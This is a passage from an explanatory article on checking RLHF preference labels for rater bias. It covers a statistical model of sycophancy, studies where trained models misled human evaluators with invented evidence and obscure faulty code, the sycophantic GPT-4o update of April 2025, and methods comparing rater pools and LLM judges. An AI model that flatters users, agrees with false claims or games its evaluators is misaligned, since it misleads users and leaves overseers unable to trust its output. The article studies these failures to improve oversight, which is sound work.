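The covariance, Cov(g, w), is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones. Training then makes agreement more common. If the starting model agrees with probability p, and the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers are m₁ and m₀, the formula becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀

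Consider a prompt with a false claim where the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 53% of the time, which, as before, gives it a score advantage of 0.12. Setting the correcting answer's score to 0 makes m₀ equal to 1. With β = 0.1, m₁ is e^1.2, or about 3.3, and Z is about 1.46. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.3 / 1.46, or about 25 points, so the trained model agrees with the false claim 45% of the time. A weaker penalty allows more:

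| Penalty strength β | Agreement with the false claim after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 73% |

If new raters from the same pool compared an answer from the trained model at β = 0.1 with one from the starting model, and only agreement affected their choice, they would prefer the trained model's answer 50.8% of the time. The developer would need about 17,000 comparisons to distinguish this from an even split, and would then interpret the result as a slight improvement.

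The factor p(1 − p) keeps the effect small when the starting model's answers rarely agree with the false claim. If one answer in a thousand agrees with it, training with β = 0.1 raises this to about three in a thousand. In practice, training stops short of the exact optimum, so these figures show the direction and possible size of the effect and are not predictions for any particular model.

Even when raters prefer answers that agree with the user, training on their choices doesn't always make a model agree more. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections equals the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer. Log-odds give great weight to answers that almost always lose. For example, 90% of the agreeing answers might each beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so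 bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters would choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons, but agreeing answers would have a slightly lower average score than corrections.

The strength of training also matters, because strong training favours the highest scores. Suppose the starting model agrees in half its answers and offers corrections in the other half. Every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of the corrections score 0 and 10% are excellent and score 3. With β = 2, training raises agreement from 50% to 55%. With stronger training, at β = 0.5, agreement falls to 15% because training heavily favours the excellent corrections.

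Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because an agreeing answer can seem kinder to the user, or because they share the user's false belief. They conjecture that the second cause would be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they haven't tested this.

### Measuring the bias in public reward models

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added remarks from a mistaken user to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's previous answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct them, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human preferences.

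On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score than the corrections. The figure was similar for three models of different designs, the largest about 17 times the size of the smallest.

They next tested whether these score differences predicted the effect of selecting answers by score. A separate language model wrote several answers to each prompt, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user's mistake on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the others. The language model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before.

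These results support the account of what happens when a reward model favours agreement. They are weaker evidence that raters caused that preference, because no human raters compared these answers. A small reward model may lack the relevant factual knowledge, and the two sets of instructions may have produced answers that differed in style as well as verdict. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models might have scored answers higher for their more encouraging style, and that they didn't control for length or sentiment.

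They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement, a penalty of β · log(m₁/m₀) subtracted from the score of each agreeing answer. In the example above, the penalty is 0.12, equal to the advantage that the raters' bias created. They haven't tested the correction in training. It requires a program that can recognise agreement and a way to know which claims are false, and fresh raters who believe the false claims can't identify them.

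### An experiment with known answers

Researchers can observe a bias passing human validation only if they use tasks with known answers and hide those answers from the raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this for reading comprehension and programming.

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The language model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit. The programming problems came from APPS, where problems have an average of 34 tests that a correct program must pass.

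Wen and colleagues trained one language model for each task and had raters judge its output before and after reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human labels to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between raters.

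The 35 raters for reading were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 for programming were students with experience in Python, who could run the programs and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues removed careless or inaccurate raters during a trial phase and paid bonuses for correct verdicts. Raters had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and didn't know which version of the model produced the output. The study covered 250 questions for each task.

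Raters approved more of the model's output after training, but its correctness barely improved. The false positive rate in the table is how often raters approved wrong output, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
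| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters misjudged its reading answers more than half the time. A developer with no answer key would have seen only the rise in approval and concluded that the model had improved.

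Raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes for reading in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the trained model's arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so raters had to rely on tests, and the programs often passed the few tests they wrote. In one case, raters recognized that the untrained model's program was wrong, though it passed 58.3% of the official tests, but approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8%.

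As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models with rewards for actual correctness and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than the training method, caused the larger increase.

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study did not always come from the pool that had supplied the training labels. A model trained on the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors misled a different group, paid readers who had the passage in front of them. The programming setup is closer to same-pool validation, because the researchers built the reward to imitate their own raters' habits.

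### A failed replication

The experiment may not show what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined its code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. They discuss problems in all three setups, and when they fixed those in one and reran it, they found no support for the original claims.

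This criticism substantially weakens the evidence that standard training produces misleading answers, and the percentages above are a poor guide to how often it would. It has less bearing on how raters judged the models' output. Whatever flaws the training had, new raters approved more of the output after training even though it was no more accurate, and only checking against an answer key revealed this. Developers can also introduce bugs into training, and they would want validation to reveal them.

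*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar combination of approval and misleading language. RLHF raised the share of a model's answers with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). This result doesn't replace the disputed experiment, because it measures language and not how often evaluators reach a wrong verdict.

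### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Favourable user tests can outweigh other warnings, as they did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

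The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI had collected three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

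| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| A/B tests, which gave the update to a small share of users | These users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, without naming sycophancy |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because the users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

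The A/B test resembled validation by held-out raters from the same pool. Its participants may not have clicked the feedback buttons that supplied the training data, but they came from the same population and judged answers to their own prompts in the same circumstances. If users tend to reward flattery, their approval in the test would be no evidence that the model wasn't flattering them. The expert testers were a different group with a different task. They knew OpenAI's written principles for the model's behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and they spent considerable time with each new model. Their vague unease was the only result that suggested a problem.

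The case doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has published no experiment that separates them. Users also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI attributed the problem to paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. People who enjoy one flattering answer may tire of flattery after several more, so the same population can judge a model differently when a developer asks a different question or waits longer.

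OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. Volunteers drawn from ChatGPT's users could easily share other users' liking for agreement. The sycophancy tests are more promising because a developer can write prompts in which the user is plainly wrong and count how often the model agrees, without asking anyone whether they liked the answer.

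## Comparing different rater pools

Fresh raters from the same pool may repeat the original raters' mistakes, so a developer can look for a second pool of raters who are likely to make different ones. Both pools label the same pairs of answers, and the developer compares agreement within each pool with agreement between the pools (cross-pool agreement). If cross-pool agreement is lower, one pool may have a bias that the other lacks.

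### The gap between the imaginary pools

Suppose the unbiased and biased pools label the same pairs. If one pool's raters pick the better answer with probability p and the other's with probability q, two raters from different pools agree with probability

cross-pool agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

On an ordinary pair, p and q are both 0.85, so agreement is 74.5%, the same as within each pool. On a misleading pair, p is 0.85 and q is 0.15, so agreement is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5%. Over all pairs, cross-pool agreement is 0.8 × 74.5% + 0.2 × 25.5% = 64.7%.

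Within-pool agreement and held-out raters gave identical results for the two pools. The 9.8-point gap shows that the pools differ, and the developer can measure it without knowing any correct answers. If raters in both pools made only random errors at the same rate, there would be no gap.

Comparing majority votes makes the gap larger. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) recommends measuring agreement between combined labels when a dataset will use them. If the developer takes the majority vote of five raters, two majorities from the same imaginary pool agree on 94.8% of pairs, and two from different pools agree on 76.9%.

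### Allowing for each pool's own noise

Real pools are rarely equally careful. Suppose the unbiased raters are right on 75% of pairs instead of 85%. They then agree with one another 62.5% of the time and with the biased raters 60.5% of the time. A developer might dismiss this two-point difference, even though the bias has lowered cross-pool agreement by seven points. Without the bias, raters who are right 75% and 85% of the time would agree on 67.5% of pairs.

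Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, offer a measure that allows for this. They first calculate a version of kappa between the pools:

κₓ = 1 − (disagreement between pools) / (disagreement expected by chance)

They then divide it by the geometric mean of the kappas within the pools, κ₁ and κ₂:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(κ₁κ₂)

The division follows a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 for correlations between noisy measurements. In the original example, κₓ is 0.294 and both internal kappas are 0.49, so the normalised value is 0.6. With the less careful unbiased raters, κₓ falls to 0.21, but the normalised value is still 0.21 / √(0.25 × 0.49) = 0.6, because only the noise has changed. A value of 1 means that the pools differ only in noise.

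Wong and colleagues applied the measure to four million judgements of facial expressions in videos by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For awe, κₓ between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08. But raters within each city hardly agreed either, with kappas of 0.12. The normalised value was 0.69, so much of the disagreement between the cities was noise.

The results for contentment were very different. Raters in Kuala Lumpur had the highest internal kappa, 0.64, compared with 0.45 in Mexico City and 0.23 in Budapest. But they showed no measurable agreement with raters in either of the other cities, while the normalised agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was 0.85. A researcher who picked the pool with the best internal agreement would have chosen the one that agreed with neither of the others. Kuala Lumpur's raters may have understood the word differently, so they weren't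 necessarily wrong.

A normalised value below 1 can also arise when the pools have different expertise. Suppose doctors are right 85% of the time on medical questions and guess on legal ones, lawyers do the reverse, and each subject makes up half the data. Two raters from the same pool agree on about 62% of pairs, but two raters from different pools agree on only 50%, so normalised κₓ is 0. Neither pool has a shared bias, because guessing favours neither answer. Calculating agreement separately for each subject would reveal the cause, since lawyers would agree with one another on only half of the medical questions.

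### Pool as a separate source of variance

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study test scores, extends this comparison to any number of pools. The researcher divides the variation in scores among sources such as the items, the raters and the test conditions, then calculates how much variation would remain with more of each. For preference labels, the rater pool can be one of these sources.

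If the developer shuffles the answers and records each A from the imaginary pools as +1 and each B as −1, the labels have a total variance of 1. Raters from different pools share κₓ, or 0.294, of that variance, and raters from the same pool share 0.49. The difference, 0.196, is the part specific to a pool.

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on a pair that both pools share | 29.4% |
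| Verdicts on a pair that differ between pools | 19.6% |
| Individual raters and random noise | 51.0% |

Averaging the labels of n raters from one pool divides the last share by n but leaves the other two unchanged. The developer can reduce the 19.6% only by averaging over more pools, and only if the pools' biases are unrelated. A study of one pool can't separate the first two rows, so it counts the whole 49% as reliable signal.

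The 19.6% comes from only two pools, so it measures how much those two differ and is a poor guide to how a third would label the same pairs. A bias that every pool shares is counted in the first row as if it were knowledge.

### The cost of detecting a gap

A small sample can produce a gap by chance or hide a real one. A standard formula gives the number of pairs needed for each condition, where the conditions are two raters from the same pool and two raters from different pools:

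n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ a(1 − a) + c(1 − c) ] / (a − c)²

Here a is agreement within a pool and c is agreement between pools. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap the size of a − c if it exists. With a = 0.745 and c = 0.647, the developer needs about 340 pairs per condition.

The cost rises steeply as misleading pairs become rarer, because the gap is squared in the denominator:

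| Misleading pairs | Cross-pool agreement | Gap | Separate samples: pairs per condition | Shared sample: pairs with two raters from each pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.7% | 9.8 points | 340 | 110 |
| 10% | 69.6% | 4.9 points | 1,300 | 310 |
| 5% | 72.05% | 2.45 points | 5,100 | 950 |

For simplicity, the formula assumes independent samples, so no pair appears in both conditions and no result affects another. In practice, a developer can ask two raters from each pool to label every pair, as in the last column. Each pair then provides comparisons within and between pools, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the random variation. If 5% of pairs are misleading, this design takes about 3,800 labels instead of 20,400.

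Real raters also label many pairs each, so one person's habits affect hundreds of results. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), a method for comparing groups of raters, handles this with a permutation test. The test shuffles group memberships among the raters, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times to measure how often random groups produce a result as extreme as the real one. The number of raters matters as well as the number of pairs, because six people can form two groups of three in only ten ways. With three raters per pool, even the largest gap could arise by chance one time in ten, however many pairs they label.

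The comparison also helps locate misleading pairs. With two raters from each imaginary pool, both raters in one pool choose A and both in the other choose B on about 13% of pairs. About 80% of these pairs are misleading, compared with 20% of the whole dataset. A developer who can investigate only a few hundred pairs should start with these.

### Experts and crowd workers

Machine translation provides one of the largest comparisons of this kind. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations from 0 to 6. They compared ten sets of translations, some human and some machine, for each of two language directions. The sets covered 1,418 news passages from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Six professionals worked on each direction, and three of them scored each passage.

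The two pools ranked the translations differently:

| Translation | Crowd score (rank) | Professional score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, human B | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) |
| English to German, human A | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) |
| English to German, best machine | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) |
| Chinese to English, human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) |
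| Chinese to English, human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) |
| Chinese to English, crowd's favourite machine | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) |

Professionals scored every human translation above every machine translation, while crowd workers scored some machine translations above human ones. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are biased towards literal translations that are easy to check. The scores for the paraphrase, a human translation made by rewording an existing one as much as possible, support this. Professionals scored it 0.37 points above the best machine translation, and crowd workers scored it 0.07 points below.

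The Chinese results are weaker evidence of bias. The crowd's top seven averages all lie between 5.03 and 5.11, so their order may be largely due to chance. Careless scoring would bunch the averages like this. Each passage also received only one crowd score, so nobody can calculate agreement within the crowd or a normalised κₓ.

There are reasons to trust the professionals beyond their credentials. Freitag and colleagues hired a second, separate group of professionals to mark and classify each error in the text, and this group also ranked all the human translations above the machine translations. In German, the best machine received about 2.4 times as many penalty points as the average of human translations A and B, mostly for errors of meaning. Anyone who knows both languages can check the marked errors, unlike a bare score.

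Comparisons of rater pools on chatbot answers are smaller. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compares votes by visitors to the website of that name with those of two graduate students acting as experts. The students judged 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. They also checked facts online, so any difference between their votes and the visitors' could reflect expertise or the extra information.

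| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Visitor and first expert | Visitor and second expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

For the contests with Llama, agreement between the experts was 14.5 points higher than the average agreement between an expert and a visitor. For GPT-3.5, the difference was only one point. The paper attributes most of the overall gap to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors. This is plausible, but the mistakes could be random. If all pairs are equally hard, visitors who are right 78% of the time and have no shared bias would produce the Llama results. Agreement between visitors would help test this, but it is again unavailable because each contest had only one visitor.

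*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared an expert group of trained, highly educated staff with an external group hired from the public. For 209 pairs of chatbot answers, each group recorded whether the first answer was better, the same or worse. The groups' verdicts matched on 70% of pairs and were opposite on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. Among the pairs with a clear winner, they matched on 77% and were opposite on 6.5%. In most disagreements, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. When both groups chose a winner, they chose the same one about 92% of the time.

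Yan and colleagues don't report agreement within either group, so the 70% could reflect noise, bias or different thresholds for calling a tie. The small number of opposite verdicts suggests that the two groups rarely had strong opposing preferences on these pairs, but it doesn't show that either group was right.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, German-speaking crowd workers labeled 1,200 items, and an expert who couldn't see their labels relabeled 120 of them. The average kappa was 0.65 between the expert and a crowd worker and 0.47 between two crowd workers. The paper says this justifies combining the crowd's labels by majority vote.

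We would expect this result if the expert followed the same standard as the crowd but made fewer random errors. It is evidence against a large bias that only the crowd has. But an expert who shared the crowd's bias and applied it more consistently would produce the same figures, and taking a majority vote would then strengthen the bias.

### Raters from different countries and social groups

Google researchers have compared raters by country, gender, age and ethnicity, mainly on questions of safety. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues recruited 96 people in the United States and India to rate 990 conversations with a chatbot. Each conversation received 40 sets of ratings on 24 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation and politics. They repeated the experiment four months later, mostly with new raters.

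American raters agreed with one another more than Indian raters did. The average distance between two raters' answers was 0.030 for Americans and 0.064 for Indians. If the distance is the share of recorded entries that differ, two Americans disagreed on about one of the 24 questions per conversation, and two Indians disagreed on about two. Women's ratings were similar to one another's and significantly different from men's. Differences between the two recruitment platforms were not statistically significant, so changing platforms may do little to create a different pool.

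On about a quarter of the conversations, between 15 and 25 of the 40 raters chose each side. Such a split could mean that everyone found the conversation hard to judge, or that two groups held firm, opposing views. Counting the votes by group would distinguish these cases.

Random error was also substantial. Among the 19 people who took part both times, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

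Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) released ratings from this kind of experiment in *DICES Dataset*, along with a second set in which 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. They avoid calling differences between groups "bias" because people with different experiences may reasonably disagree about what is safe.

Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed the second set after removing 19 unreliable raters. For each group, they divided the agreement among its members by the agreement between members and outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. White men had a ratio of 1.26, which Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute to their tendency to call conversations safe. Asian women had a ratio of 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. The result for white men comes from only nine raters, although it remained significant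 after correction for the number of groups tested.

In a larger dataset, about 4,300 people from eight world regions judged whether social media comments were offensive. In six of the regions, raters agreed with one another significantly more than with people elsewhere. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest ratio, 1.36.

These ratios don't correct for one group rating more carefully than another. If members of one group are right 85% of the time and outsiders 75%, and neither group has a shared bias, the first group's ratio is 0.49 / 0.35 = 1.4 and the outsiders' is 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.7. Noise alone can therefore produce a high ratio for one group and a low one for another, and a permutation test would still find the difference significant. Normalised κₓ would be 1 here, so it is a better measure for testing whether the groups have different biases.

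### What a gap leaves open

Even a large, well-measured gap doesn't show which pool is right. The rows of the table differ in which pairs mislead each pool. In every row, each rater follows their pool's usual verdict 85% of the time, so agreement within each pool is always 74.5%.

| Misleads only pool 1 | Misleads only pool 2 | Misleads both | Cross-pool agreement | Accuracy, pool 1 | Accuracy, pool 2 |
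|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 64.7% | 85% | 71% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 64.7% | 71% | 85% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 64.7% | 78% | 78% |
| 0% | 20% | 30% | 64.7% | 64% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 74.5% | 71% | 71% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 74.5% | 85% | 85% |

The gap depends only on the pairs that mislead one pool and not the other. Replacing the first pool's labels with the second's could therefore improve the data, make it worse or make no difference. The last two rows show that two pools can agree while sharing a bias.

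Disagreement between two pools limits their average accuracy, just as it does for two raters. If the pools' majorities choose different answers on 20% of factual pairs, their average accuracy can't exceed 90%.

On other questions, both pools may be right by their own values. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate disagreement worth preserving from disagreement caused by problems such as poor training. If Indian and American raters differ over whether a political joke is safe, the developer has to decide whose standard the product should follow, but if they differ over whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, the developer should check the medical evidence. Sorting pairs into factual questions and questions of taste before measuring the gap makes the result easier to interpret.

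The choice of second pool matters most when the two pools' ratings don't differ, because both pools may share the same bias. People in two countries may be equally impressed by confident prose about medicine, so comparing their ratings would be a weak test for that bias. Pharmacists would be a better second pool because they are less likely to need tone to judge whether an answer is correct. They might still share the public's preference for long answers, so a developer who also suspects a length bias needs a different comparison.

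### Language models as a second pool

A developer can also use language models as the second pool. They are cheap and make fewer random errors than people, which makes a gap between the pools easier to measure.

For *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data in Chinese, three doctoral students and six language models judged 300 pairs of answers. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs, any two models on 90% to 96%, and any student and model on 74% to 90%. The paper concludes that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences.

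The averages support this for these three students. Agreement was 78.4% between students, 92.7% between models and 82.9% between a student and a model. If the two groups differed only in noise, the formula for equally hard pairs predicts 84.8% agreement between a student and a model. The two-point difference is small enough to arise by chance with 300 pairs. This calculation is approximate because the students could also record a tie.

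A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another without being a better judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when neither called a tie, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4 could achieve this by choosing the popular answer more consistently than a person does. A reward model fitted to the biased pool's labels also chooses the popular answer more consistently, and it is wrong on every misleading pair.

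Other studies find less agreement. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged contests that visitors to the website had voted on. When both picked a winner, they agreed in 2,298 contests and disagreed in 1,102, an agreement rate of 68%. GPT-4.1 called only about 4% of the contests ties, so it often chose a winner where the visitor saw none. Each contest had only one vote, so we again can't tell whether the disagreements come from careless visitors or a difference in taste.

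Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 label 85 pairs, mostly ones on which the expert and external groups had disagreed. GPT-4 matched the experts on 64% of the pairs and the external group on 44%. They compare the 64% with the 70% agreement between the two human groups and conclude that AI labels are less consistent with experts. That comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because the 85 pairs were unusually contentious. GPT-4 may also have matched the experts more often than the external group because it shared the experts' preferences, not because it judged more accurately.

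Several models shouldn't count as several independent rater pools, because they are trained on overlapping text and some are trained on one another's answers. High agreement among them could reflect a shared bias as easily as shared knowledge. Models can also have biases that people lack, such as favouring whichever answer appears first. *TaP* guarded against this by showing each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the scores.

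The greatest difficulty with model judges is that developers have trained many of them on human preference labels. A model trained on labels that favour confident prose may favour it too, so its agreement with the raters would partly reflect a shared bias. Suppose a model judge is as noisy as a rater from the unbiased pool but has learned the biased pool's mistake on three quarters of the misleading pairs. Only 5% of the dataset can then reveal the bias, and the number of pairs needed per condition rises from about 340 to 5,100. If the model has learned the mistake on every misleading pair, no number of pairs is enough to detect the bias.

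## Giving raters more information

Experts may disagree with ordinary raters because they are more skilled or because they have more information. The two graduate students in the Chatbot Arena comparison, for example, had both advantages. A developer can separate the two effects by keeping the rater pool the same and changing only what raters can see and do. An informed rater has time, sources, tools or knowledge of outcomes that the original raters lacked.

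### Randomising what raters know

The cleanest design is to divide raters from one pool at random into two groups. Both groups judge the same pairs, with the same instructions, pay and time limit, but only one group gets extra help, such as a drug reference book. Nobody judges a pair twice, because remembering the first verdict could affect the second. The groups differ in skill and taste only by chance, so any difference in their labels larger than chance would produce must come from the extra help.

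*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment that split a pool of online raters into ten non-overlapping groups, each with about 80 active members. The groups checked facts with different kinds of AI help, such as selected parts of an AI model's research or two AI arguments for opposite verdicts.

Agreement within the informed group is a poor measure of whether the help worked. The table shows what could happen if all the raters came from the biased pool:

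| Effect of the extra information | Right on ordinary pairs | Right on misleading pairs | Agreement | Accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 15% | 74.5% | 71% |
| Removes the bias | 85% | 85% | 74.5% | 85% |
| Removes part of the bias | 85% | 50% | 69.6% | 78% |
| Only reduces random errors | 95% | 5% | 90.5% | 77% |

Removing all of the bias leaves agreement between raters unchanged, while removing only part of it lowers agreement. Agreement rises most when raters make fewer slips but still believe the confident answer.

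The direction in which labels move is better evidence. In the random-flip model, noise pulls the vote on each pair towards 50%, so reducing noise moves the vote away from 50% but can't move it across. If most uninformed raters choose one answer and most informed raters choose the other, with enough raters to rule out chance, the information must have done more than reduce noise. A vote that moves from 85% to 60% is harder to interpret, because the information may have corrected some raters or merely confused them.

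A developer with few raters per pair can check whether disagreements lean in one direction across many pairs. Suppose one informed and one uninformed rater judge the same 1,000 pairs, and the information removes the bias completely. Suppose also that the more confident answer is wrong on every misleading pair and right on half of the ordinary ones. The two raters will disagree on about 353 pairs. On about 247 of these, the uninformed rater will choose the more confident answer and the informed rater will choose the more hesitant one. On the other 106, the choices will be reversed. If the information had no effect, the disagreements would split about evenly between the two directions.

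Some raters may be unable to use the information they are given. A developer can test this with two pools of raters, such as pharmacists and members of the public, by giving a reference book to a random half of each. If the book brings the public's labels into line with the pharmacists', the public mainly lacked information. If the labels still differ, the cause may be a difference in training or taste.

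### Help from an AI critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied raters who had help from CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out problems in code. The raters came from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data, and their median experience with Python was five years. They wrote reviews of programs, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. In the assisted condition, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments, which raters could keep, edit, delete or add to.

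Other raters preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones 60.4% of the time on programs with bugs that earlier raters had caught. Assisted reviews covered the serious problems more completely, but they also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs. The reviews' writers and comparers came from the same pool, so a bias they shared could have gone undetected. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by showing the comparers a description of a known bug in each program.

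In a second experiment, the researchers looked for errors in answers that a rater had already called "flawless". CriticGPT examined a large set of these answers from ChatGPT's training data, most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, another rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

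The 6% is a useful baseline, because a second rating of an answer already rated perfect can't be higher than the first. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, the problems it exposed would affect 6% of all the answers, no more than second raters found unaided. A fairer test would give the flagged answers to two random groups of raters and show the critique to only one group.

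AI critiques didn't significantly improve raters' accuracy on the task most like preference labeling. McAleese and colleagues gave raters 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two programs solved a difficult competition problem. One program had passed the official tests and the other had failed. The critiques came from an early critic that wrote one per program, so a newer critic might do better. Raters in another experiment preferred the assisted reviews, but the critiques barely helped in this one, where the correct answers were known.

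### Judging after the outcome is known

Raters can also judge a proposal again after someone has tried it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with research ideas about language models, some written by experts and the others by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored the written proposals without knowing their source.

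For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, which the team had assigned at random within topics the researcher had chosen. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. A second set of 58 reviewers, also unaware of the source, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table gives average scores from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
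|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | 1.35 |

The last column is the most useful. If the second reviewers were just stricter, they should have marked down both kinds of idea by similar amounts. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures, so strictness alone doesn't explain the shift. The apparent reversal in ranking is less certain. Human ideas scored higher than AI ideas after execution, but with only 43 projects the difference wasn't statistically significant on any measure.

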